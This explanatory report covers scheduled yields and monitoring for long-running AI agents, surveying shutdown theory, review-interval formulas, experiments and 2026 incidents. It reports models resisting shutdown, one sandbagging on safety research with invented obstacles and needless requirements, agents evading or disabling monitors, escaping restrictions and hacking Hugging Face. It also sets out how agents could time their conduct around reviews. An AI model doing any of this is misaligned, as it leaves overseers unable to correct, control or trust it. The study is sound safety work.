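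Suppose an agent's only goal is to sell as many tickets as possible for a concert next month. At each yield, the monitor might shut it down or forbid sales to resellers, and either would reduce sales. If the agent works out that it will sell more tickets without the yield, it has a reason to avoid yielding, even if it has no fear of being switched off. Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

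The opposite disposition is *corrigibility*. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. Such an agent also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and ensures that people can still correct any new agents it creates.

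In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference that most agents will avoid shutdown because survival helps with many goals. An agent can have several goals at once, and one of them may be to respect what people ask. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing may do harm.

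Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, support the pessimistic view with a theorem about situations that an agent never met in training. The theorem applies to any reward function that makes shutdown the agent's best choice. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, and the agent gives enough weight to the future, shutdown is no longer its best choice. With many such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has many counterparts that don't.

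This argument makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions. Thorstad finds that implausible. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if its training never included one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to obey many kinds of stop request will probably obey a new kind.

Thorstad, however, mainly disputes the claim that it would be hard to shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. His objections are weaker for a yield bound, which has to hold during ordinary work, when a request to stop doesn't signal disaster and the agent may treat it as a nuisance.

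### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when an agent would want to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot can act immediately and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and shutdown is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
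| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to U being +10 and a 30% probability to U being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the human knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving the switch alone.

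With a rational human, the gain from waiting is always

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

In the example, this is the smaller of 7 and 3. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well but could also turn out badly.

This incentive disappears if the human makes too many mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot prefers to act at once when e is above 30%, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice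 depends on only five statistics.

A robot may fail to defer even to a competent human. If it is certain about U, it gains nothing by waiting, and if it can learn about U from other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch first and decide after learning more. The argument also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the human. The ticket seller has no reason to wait because it doesn't want that.

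The game has only one round, and over repeated yields the robot can lose its incentive to wait. Suppose that after many approvals its doubt has fallen from 30% to 1%. It now gains only 0.1 from waiting, so waiting is worse than acting at once if the monitor errs 2% of the time. The game also leaves out delay. If the delay from each review lowers the payoff by 0.5, waiting was still worthwhile at first but now loses 0.4. A designer could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes it less useful.

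### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define good behaviour at shutdown without making any assumption about the agent's motives. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could discourage a user from ending the conversation or ignore a request to end it. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is the human's request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. The "do" means that the agent must obey even when the request comes in circumstances where the human wouldn't normally make it.
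- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting down is at least zero. This prevents the agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to stop it.

An agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and it obeys. Otherwise, the human either stops it anyway or lets it continue, which is at least as good as stopping on average. The overall result is therefore no worse than always shutting down, which has an expected value of at least zero under the caution condition.

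Carey and Everitt study a single request, but they note that the same problem can be posed at each moment of a longer run. They mention the need for constant supervision as a drawback. Scheduled yields make this more practical by giving the human set times to be vigilant, but the human then has to judge everything the agent might do before the next yield. Because the guarantee is about averages, it permits a small chance of disaster if the likely benefits are large enough. The agent must also be cautious at every yield, so it can't stop halfway through switching a hospital's records.

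Carey and Everitt raise a serious objection themselves. Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of what the human truly values. A designer who could specify those values could build an agent to pursue them directly, and would have much less need for instructions. They answer that the definition gives other methods a target. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, for example, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. But they expect some existing methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with probability one, a standard that a tired reviewer won't meet at the fortieth yield of the day.

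### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes training agents not to care when they are shut down. He calls an agent's possible "life" a *trajectory*. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "No preference" here means that the agent chooses between them at random.

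Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions imply a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the ticket seller can try to persuade the monitor to let it continue. It would make 10 fewer sales, but its chance of getting past the first yield would rise from 50% to 90%.

| | Sales if shut down at the first yield | Sales if shut down at the second yield | Average |
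|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the monitor alone | 100 (50% chance) | 300 (50% chance) | 200 |
| Persuades the monitor | 90 (10% chance) | 290 (90% chance) | 270 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and persuades the monitor. A neutral agent compares the rows separately for each length and leaves the monitor alone, since 100 is more than 90 and 300 is more than 290. Thornley makes the argument with an agent that wants only paperclips, so it doesn't depend on the agent having good goals.

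To train such an agent, developers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and hide from it which lengths it chose before. Thornley reports that this worked on simple reinforcement-learning agents. One worry is that agents with gaps in their preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free, so they might fill the gaps to protect themselves. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

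Thorstad objects that Thornley's training method reduces performance. He describes a grid world in which an agent collects coins for two moves, or for five if it first presses a button that extends the game. Agents that Cullen and colleagues trained with this method choose between the short and long games at random, even when the long one offers far more coins. The number of coins they can miss has no upper limit, and Thorstad doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies this loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

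Scheduled yields partly remove this drawback. The monitor decides how long the run lasts, so the agent can run for a long time without wanting to. The objection still applies when the agent has to keep itself running for the user's sake, for example by renewing its server contract.

POST has a bigger gap here, because it covers only the length of a run. A monitor may redirect an agent at a yield and let it work for just as long. If the paperclip agent compares ten hours of full production with ten hours of slower, safer production, it can prefer the first and may try to prevent the correction. Thornley deliberately limits the proposal to shutdown and sets aside whether agents accept modification. Also, neutrality only stops the agent from giving something up to influence when it is shut down. If the agent could influence the monitor without giving anything up, POST alone would give it no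 reason to refrain.

### Nayebi's five ordered values

Nayebi accepts that a task reward alone won't make an agent corrigible and adds four values that outrank it. The agent maximises

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights α fall from first to last. In order, the values are:

1. Proposing each action and waiting for approval.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
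4. Avoiding irreversible side effects.
5. Doing the task, with a reward no larger than B in either direction.

The gaps between the weights prevent the agent from trading a higher-priority value for a lower-priority one. For example, α₃ has to exceed ½α₄ + Bα₅, so no gain in the last two values can make a lie worthwhile. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimises irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task. Unlike in the off-switch game, this result doesn't require the agent to be uncertain or the human to be rational.

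For T rounds, with values that the agent has learned imperfectly, the probability of at least one violation is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where ε measures the errors in learning and planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount on each later round.

For repeated yields, the theorem as stated is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of these margins is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. So α₄ has to exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because both sides of the inequality grow together.

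Even for those agents, the bound quickly becomes useless as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is 111 for three rounds and about 1.1 billion for ten, so the ten-round bound is below 100% only if ε × C is less than about one in a billion.

A designer could instead apply the one-round result by treating each segment as a single action. The agent would describe its next 30 minutes of work, wait for approval, do the work and yield. But the one-round proof doesn't cover an agent that plans across segments. Nayebi sees the remaining problem as learning the five values accurately, and acknowledges that existing measures of honesty and side effects work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens and need richer data for agents that run for hours.

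### What a known schedule changes

An agent has a reason to influence a yield only if it values what comes afterwards. Suppose it expects later segments to be worth V, gives them weight δ compared with the current one, and can raise its chance of continuing by q at a cost of c. The attempt is worthwhile if

δ × q × V > c.

With V = 100, q = 0.1 and c = 2, this is true only when δ is above 0.2. An agent that values only the current segment has δ = 0, so it has no reason to influence the next one.

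An agent this short-sighted has no reason to leave its work in good order or to avoid damage that will appear only after the yield. It might also try to delay the yield if more time means more reward, so the designer should give no credit for anything it achieves after the deadline. Such an agent is also hard to train, because developers usually want a finished task, and rewarding the agent for finishing gives it a reason to care about every segment.

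An agent that values later segments can plan around a known schedule without breaking the yield bound. It might do easily checked work just before a yield and leave questionable work until just after one, when the next inspection is furthest away. It could also spread a plan over several segments so that no single review shows enough of it to cause concern.

Contributors to AI safety forums have discussed yields that depend on progress, such as having an AI halt whenever it is 99.95% sure that it has improved its objective by at least 1%. An AI whose real goal is only the next 1% has much less reason to get around these halts than one that aims to improve the objective as far as possible, for which they are obstacles.

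But a small goal doesn't guarantee small effects. Suppose a sales agent aims for a 1% gain in each segment. It achieves the first six gains by improving product descriptions, but then the easiest way to gain another 1% is to post fake reviews. The monitor finds nothing wrong at the first six yields, and the harm happens in the seventh segment. Forum replies recommended inspecting the strategies the AI is considering as well as its results, and pointed out that such frequent oversight would slow it down.

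A forum post called *Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* proposes a panel that votes every n days. The AI receives a score of −1 by default. If more than, say, 90% of the panel agrees that it has done nothing horrible, it gets +1 instead. With 20 panel members, approval takes 19 votes.

A reply warned that the AI might deceive the panel, do good things that make later harm easier, or decide that the punishment was worth enduring. The proposer suggested digitally signing the scores, keeping the AI away from its own code, and interviewing panel members in person to check that nobody had compromised them. These measures would make the panel harder to influence, but the AI would still want to influence it because the votes determine its score. And if the panel withholds approval, the AI gets a bad score but keeps running. If the AI instead needed the panel to renew a lease, withholding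 approval would end its permission to act, even if it didn't care about the score.

### Fixed and random yield times

A supervisor can make yields less predictable while keeping the same maximum interval between them. Suppose the yield bound is 30 minutes and an agent begins a harmful six-minute action as soon as it gets control back.

| When the agent yields | Average interval | Chance of a yield within the six minutes |
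|---|---|---|
| Always at minute 30 | 30 minutes | 0% |
| At a random time between minutes 20 and 30 | 25 minutes | 0% |
| At a random time between minutes 0 and 30 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| With a 5% chance each minute, and always at minute 30 | about 16 minutes | about 26% |

Choosing a random yield time between 20 and 30 minutes leaves the first 20 minutes free of inspection. A random time between 0 and 30 minutes becomes easier to predict as the interval goes on, since an agent still running at minute 24 must yield within six minutes. With a constant 5% chance of yielding, the timing becomes no easier to predict until the deadline is close.

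The last two schedules need about twice as many reviews as a fixed 30-minute one. A monitor who can do that many could instead use a fixed 15-minute schedule, which has a tighter bound. For errors that begin at random moments, the average wait until the next yield would then be 7.5 minutes. It is 10 minutes when the intervals vary randomly between 0 and 30 minutes, because more errors begin in the long intervals. Random timing is therefore worth using only if the agent may be timing its behaviour.

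The supervisor has to draw the random times itself and keep them where the agent can't read them. The agent also needs frequent safe stopping points, because it can't prepare for a yield it doesn't know about.

### Experiments on shutdown resistance

The best-known experiments are by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who first reported them in 2025. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

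When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad doubts that this shows a general problem. The task could not cause significant harm, the evidence came from one task in one study, and most of the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came from one model. He also cites work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, who found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the prompt gave the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the models.

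Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is reasonable for models given a clear instruction to comply, but the twelve include o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in most of the runs that lacked one. For a system with scheduled yields, the results support stating the rule explicitly but give little reason to rely on the model to follow it.

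### A larger test in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026, with Thornley as a co-author) partly answers the complaint about relying on one task. The study inserts a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and tests what a model does next. It covers seven models and 150 programming tasks and developer sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

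Most models complied almost every time. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recorded conversations between developers and agents. The Terminal-Bench 2 results show how much the signature mattered. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake request in a file or query result, so the right response was to continue.

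| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

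Without a signature, a model may treat its operator and an impostor alike, either obeying both or ignoring both. Some models didn't stop even after using a signature to confirm that the request was genuine. In the developer conversations, about 61% of the non-compliant responses followed a successful check.

On Terminal-Bench, the reason models gave most often for not complying with a shutdown request was that it looked suspicious. In other responses, they put the task first or said the work was nearly finished. Non-compliance there was highest, at 6.4%, when the request was labelled as a scheduled shutdown, and in those cases models usually put the task first. A yield that saves the agent's work and lets it resume might provoke less resistance, but Biyani and colleagues tested only shutdown.

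At 48 yields a day, even a 1% failure rate would mean at least one ignored request on about 38% of days, if the failures were independent.

These tests may also miss some resistance. They recorded the model's reply to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that kept its operator from making one would have counted as fully compliant. All the tasks involved software, and the models had only the goals those tasks gave them. The models may have recognised that they were being tested. When two other models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, they gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of about 95% and 98%, and the developer conversations 79%.

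### What holds if the agent resists

None of the three proposals guarantees that the agent will yield, so a designer should work out what happens if the agent's disposition turns out to be bad.

| Guarantee | What still holds if the agent resists | What depends on its disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Control passes on time | The supervisor suspends the agent at the deadline, provided the agent can't alter or bypass the supervisor. | Any yield before the deadline that the agent has to choose for itself |
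| The agent's effects stop | The gate refuses new external actions. | Whether the agent has already started work that the supervisor can't reach |
| The monitor sees what happened | The supervisor and gate keep their own logs. | Whether the agent's explanations are honest and complete |
| The monitor can still do something about it | The gate holds the irreversible actions that the designer has listed. | Whether the agent has avoided other lasting damage, or made itself too costly to stop |

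The condition in the first row is hard to meet because a resisting agent has a reason to look for weaknesses in the supervisor. A more capable agent is more likely to find one, so a supervisor that was secure against one model may not be secure against its successor.

The agent's disposition matters most when the monitor returns control. The supervisor can add a correction to the agent's instructions, but it can't make the agent follow them. A monitor who suspects that the agent will ignore the correction can reduce the agent's permissions or end the run.

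## Choosing the interval and what a monitor can catch

Shortening the yield bound gives errors less time to do damage but takes up more of the monitor's time. A simple calculation can balance the two, although it leaves out some of the worst kinds of harm.

### Balancing reviews against faults

Suppose an agent yields every τ hours and each review costs C dollars. A *fault* here is an error that keeps doing harm until somebody stops it. Faults begin at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and each does h dollars of harm per hour. For now, suppose the monitor catches every fault at the next yield.

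The agent yields 1/τ times an hour, so reviews cost C/τ per hour. A fault lasts τ/2 hours on average before the next yield, so it does hτ/2 of harm. The total expected cost per hour is

C/τ + λhτ/2.

As the interval grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/τ² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2C / (λh)).

In a hypothetical case where a review costs $5, a fault begins once every 100 hours on average (λ = 0.01) and each fault does $200 of harm an hour, the best interval is √5 hours, or about 2.2.

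| Interval | Cost of reviews per hour | Cost of faults per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $10.00 | $0.50 | $10.50 |
| 1 hour | $5.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 2.2 hours | $2.24 | $2.24 | $4.47 |
| 4 hours | $1.25 | $4.00 | $5.25 |
| 8 hours | $0.63 | $8.00 | $8.63 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, so rough estimates are good enough. For example, a designer who overestimates the fault rate by a factor of four will choose half the best interval and incur that 25% increase. The designer also has to set the timer slightly shorter than the chosen interval to allow for the delay in suspending the agent.

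C is harder to estimate than it looks. Five dollars pays for six minutes of a reviewer who earns $50 an hour. If the agent takes a step every 12 seconds, it takes about 670 steps in 2.2 hours, which leaves the reviewer about half a second per step. A monitor that reads everything needs more time after a longer interval, but that reading costs the same per hour of the agent's work whatever the interval, so it doesn't change which interval is best.

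C should therefore include only the costs of a yield that don't depend on the interval's length, such as the time a reviewer needs to get back into the task and the time the agent sits idle. If an hour of the agent's work is worth $20 and the reviewer takes half an hour to respond, C rises from $5 to $15 and the best interval lengthens from 2.2 to 3.9 hours.

### The same formula for computer checkpoints

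Computer operators in the 1970s had a similar problem. Long jobs sometimes crashed, so operators saved a job's state at regular *checkpoints* and restarted it from the latest one. Saving too often wasted time, and saving too rarely meant repeating a lot of work. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the interval that loses the least time:

T_c = √(2 × T_s × T_f),

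where T_s is the time it takes to save the state and T_f is the average time between failures. This is the yield formula with every cost measured in machine time. C becomes T_s, λ becomes 1/T_f, and h becomes 1 because an hour of lost work takes an hour to repeat.

Young applied his formula for the best interval between checkpoints to an IBM computer that failed every 14.7 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save its state. The result was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), engineers and researchers have used the formula for fifty years.

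Young assumed that operators notice a failure at about the time it happens. That is reasonable for a crash, but an agent's fault can keep doing harm until somebody notices it.

A monitor that finds a fault may also have to roll the agent back, which discards good work too. If the fault began in the latest interval, returning to the previous yield discards τ hours of work. If that work is worth $20 an hour, the best interval falls from 2.2 to about 2.0 hours.

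### When a review can miss a fault

Now suppose each review catches a fault with probability p, independently of earlier reviews. The fault lasts τ/2 on average until the first review, and each miss adds another τ. The expected number of misses is (1 − p)/p, so the average duration is

τ/2 + τ(1 − p)/p = τ(1/p − 1/2).

The best interval becomes √(C / (λh(1/p − 1/2))). With the same illustrative costs:

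| Chance that a review catches the fault | Average duration of a fault | Best interval | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 intervals | 2.2 hours | $4.47 |
| 90% | 0.61 intervals | 2.0 hours | $4.94 |
| 50% | 1.5 intervals | 1.3 hours | $7.75 |
| 20% | 4.5 intervals | 45 minutes | $13.42 |

Missed faults also get into the saved copies. If each review catches only half of all faults, a fault has a 1 in 8 chance of surviving at least three reviews before the monitor finds it, and the last three copies would then all contain it. The supervisor would have to keep the last seven copies to have a 99% chance that at least one predates the fault.

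### Where the calculation breaks down

**Immediate harm.** If a fault does all its damage at once, for example by deleting the only backup, the damage doesn't depend on τ. More frequent reviews can at most prevent a repeat, so such actions need approval beforehand.

Occasionally a yield might fall between an agent preparing an action and taking it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote but never ran scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing e-mail. A monitor reviewing the agent's work after it wrote the scripts could have removed them, but a timer can't ensure that a review happens then.

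**Faults that reviews repeatedly miss.** The calculation assumes each review has an independent chance of catching a fault. In practice, a monitor that didn't recognise a fault at the first yield may not recognise it at the fiftieth. Suppose a run lasts 100 hours and the monitor can never detect a tenth of all faults. Those faults last 50 hours on average and cost 0.001 × 50 × $200 = $10 per hour, however often the monitor looks. That is more than twice the total cost with perfect reviews.

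In a recent example, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on safety research than it was capable of (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). The model added unnecessary requirements, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and the researchers noticed it first.

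OpenAI then gave Astra matched programming tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz, says there is no evidence that this was strategic and suggests that the model finds such tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse openly. Whatever the cause, reviewing the same sessions more often with the same monitors probably would not have helped much.

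The harm from a fault can accelerate. For example, an intruder who obtains one password can use it to find others, and so may do more damage in the second hour than in the first. If the harm after t hours is $200 × t² instead of $200 × t, the average harm per fault is $200 × τ²/3, and the best interval is the cube root of 3C / (2λ × 200), or about 1.6 hours. Reviewing every eight hours would then cost about $43 per hour, compared with $8.63 when harm grows steadily.

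**A changing fault rate.** A stuck agent may be more likely to misbehave than one that is making progress. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that agents were more likely to probe the limits of their test environment the longer they could work. The agents had also begun exchanging messages without permission. The 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

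A supervisor could shorten the interval when progress stalls. If the fault rate quadruples, the best interval halves, from 2.2 hours to 1.1 in the example.

### People and automated monitors

An automated monitor reads much faster than a person and works at any hour. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. At ten seconds per event, one person would need about 47 hours to read them. Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models instead, but complained that the models' safety filters had blocked the analysis. An automated monitor must therefore be able to read about harmful behaviour without refusing.

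Automated reviews are also cheap. If a review costs 5 cents and catches half of all faults, the formula gives an interval of about 8 minutes and a total cost of 77 cents per hour. With a person who charges $5 per review and catches 90%, the total would be $4.94 per hour. But the automated monitor's advantage depends on each review having an independent chance of catching a fault, so the comparison is misleading if the monitor keeps missing the same one.

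A second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both, but if they are copies of one model with the same instructions, nearly 20% may. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's mistaken assumptions, so a designer has reason to use a different model, or at least different evidence. For example, one monitor could read the agent's reasoning while another checks the changes to files.

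Human monitors can lose focus. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A reviewer who approves routine yields all day has a similar job, because faults are rare.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in 1999 with a simple flight simulation, in which a computer aid warned some volunteers about events they had to respond to. When the aid gave no warning of an event, those volunteers missed it far more often than volunteers who had no aid. The volunteers were students doing a simulated task, but the same thing could easily happen to a reviewer who reads only an automated monitor's warnings.

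This matters for systems that use people as the last stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) outlines four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses probes to look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer in such a system passes on only what it finds suspicious, people never see the faults that the first layer misses. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal some of those faults.

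A designer can reduce the problem by having people review a random sample of the segments that no monitor flagged. If they check 5% of these, a fault that persists for 45 segments has a 90% chance of appearing in at least one segment they check, though they still have to recognise it. Reviewers can also practise on planted faults, much as airport screeners practise on images of weapons projected onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. This keeps reviewers alert and gives an estimate of p.

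A monitor that catches 95% of planted faults may do much worse on a fault nobody has thought of. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises an early December article in which OpenAI warns that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise the tests. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour, but the results don't show how often that behaviour occurs in normal use, so they don't give a value for λ.

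The estimates can also go out of date when the agent changes. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Yields triggered by time and by events

A designer can make the agent yield in response to events as well as on a timer, for example when it tries to open a forbidden file or suddenly changes its plan. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes such a system, which compares the agent's current goals with its declared ones and halts the agent if they diverge. It also sends actions in certain risk classes to a person for approval.

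Khan and colleagues propose a maximum time to halt. In one example, a medical agent that tries to read records without consent has to stop within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability. This is much shorter than any practical yield bound, but it limits the time to respond to an unauthorised attempt, not the time between reviews. The system can meet the limit only if it recognises the attempt. They report no experiments, so their figures are targets that nobody has yet shown to be achievable.

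An event trigger makes frequent scheduled reviews less necessary because fewer faults go undetected until the next review. If a trigger catches 90% of faults immediately and scheduled reviews catch the rest, the best interval in the illustrative example rises from 2.2 hours to about 7.1, and the total cost drops from $4.47 to $1.41 per hour. A false alarm every five hours, at $5 each, would raise the total to only $2.41 per hour.

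A maximum interval limits how long the remaining faults can escape review, and it still applies when the trigger itself fails. Rao (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that OpenAI's agents had disabled a system meant to detect misbehaviour. A disabled monitor sends no alerts, which is easy to mistake for good behaviour. A separate timer would still suspend the agent, provided the agent couldn't disable the timer too.

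The timer is a useful backstop only if the scheduled review checks for more than the trigger does. A review that relies only on the same automated monitor will miss the same faults. Instead, a person could read the raw log, or a different model could compare the agent's work with the original request.

The supervisor also has to decide when to restart the timer. Suppose the bound is 30 minutes and the agent sets off a trivial alert in minute 29. The agent yields, the monitor dismisses the alert, and the timer restarts. An agent could repeat this indefinitely and satisfy the yield bound without ever being fully reviewed. To prevent this, the supervisor can keep a second timer that restarts only after somebody has reviewed everything the agent has done since the last full review.

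### OpenAI's monitor for a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company added event-triggered pauses to a model that works alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not covered this behaviour. The company noticed it because it had limited access to a group of employees and was monitoring the model's use, and it then paused access.

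Some existing controls examined one action at a time, but OpenAI found that each action could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that reads the entire *trajectory*, or everything the agent has done so far in the session. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

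OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and gave users a better view of what the agent had done. The model was worse at remembering its instructions on long runs, so the company trained it to remember them, and says this made it follow them for longer.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

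This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure p. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many bad actions the monitor caught. It also notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. So a replay with no bad action could mean that the model behaved better by chance. Since OpenAI used failures it already knew about, the test couldn't show how well the monitor would recognise new kinds of failure.

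The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Fewer false alarms save users time, but each adjustment increases the risk of missing a real fault. The monitor also doesn't limit the time between yields, because a session it never flags can continue without a pause.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI published that account on the day it found evidence that some of its other agents had attacked Hugging Face. Those agents ran in a research environment without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's incident report shows that people had several chances to stop related activity before the attack.

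- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
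- **8 July:** Agents got around the new restrictions and reached the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.
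- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

On 27 June, staff had evidence that something was wrong and the power to stop the run, but they judged that it could continue. The agents kept running while staff investigated, so this wasn't a yield, though a yield would have put the same people in much the same position. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other at the time, and admits that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

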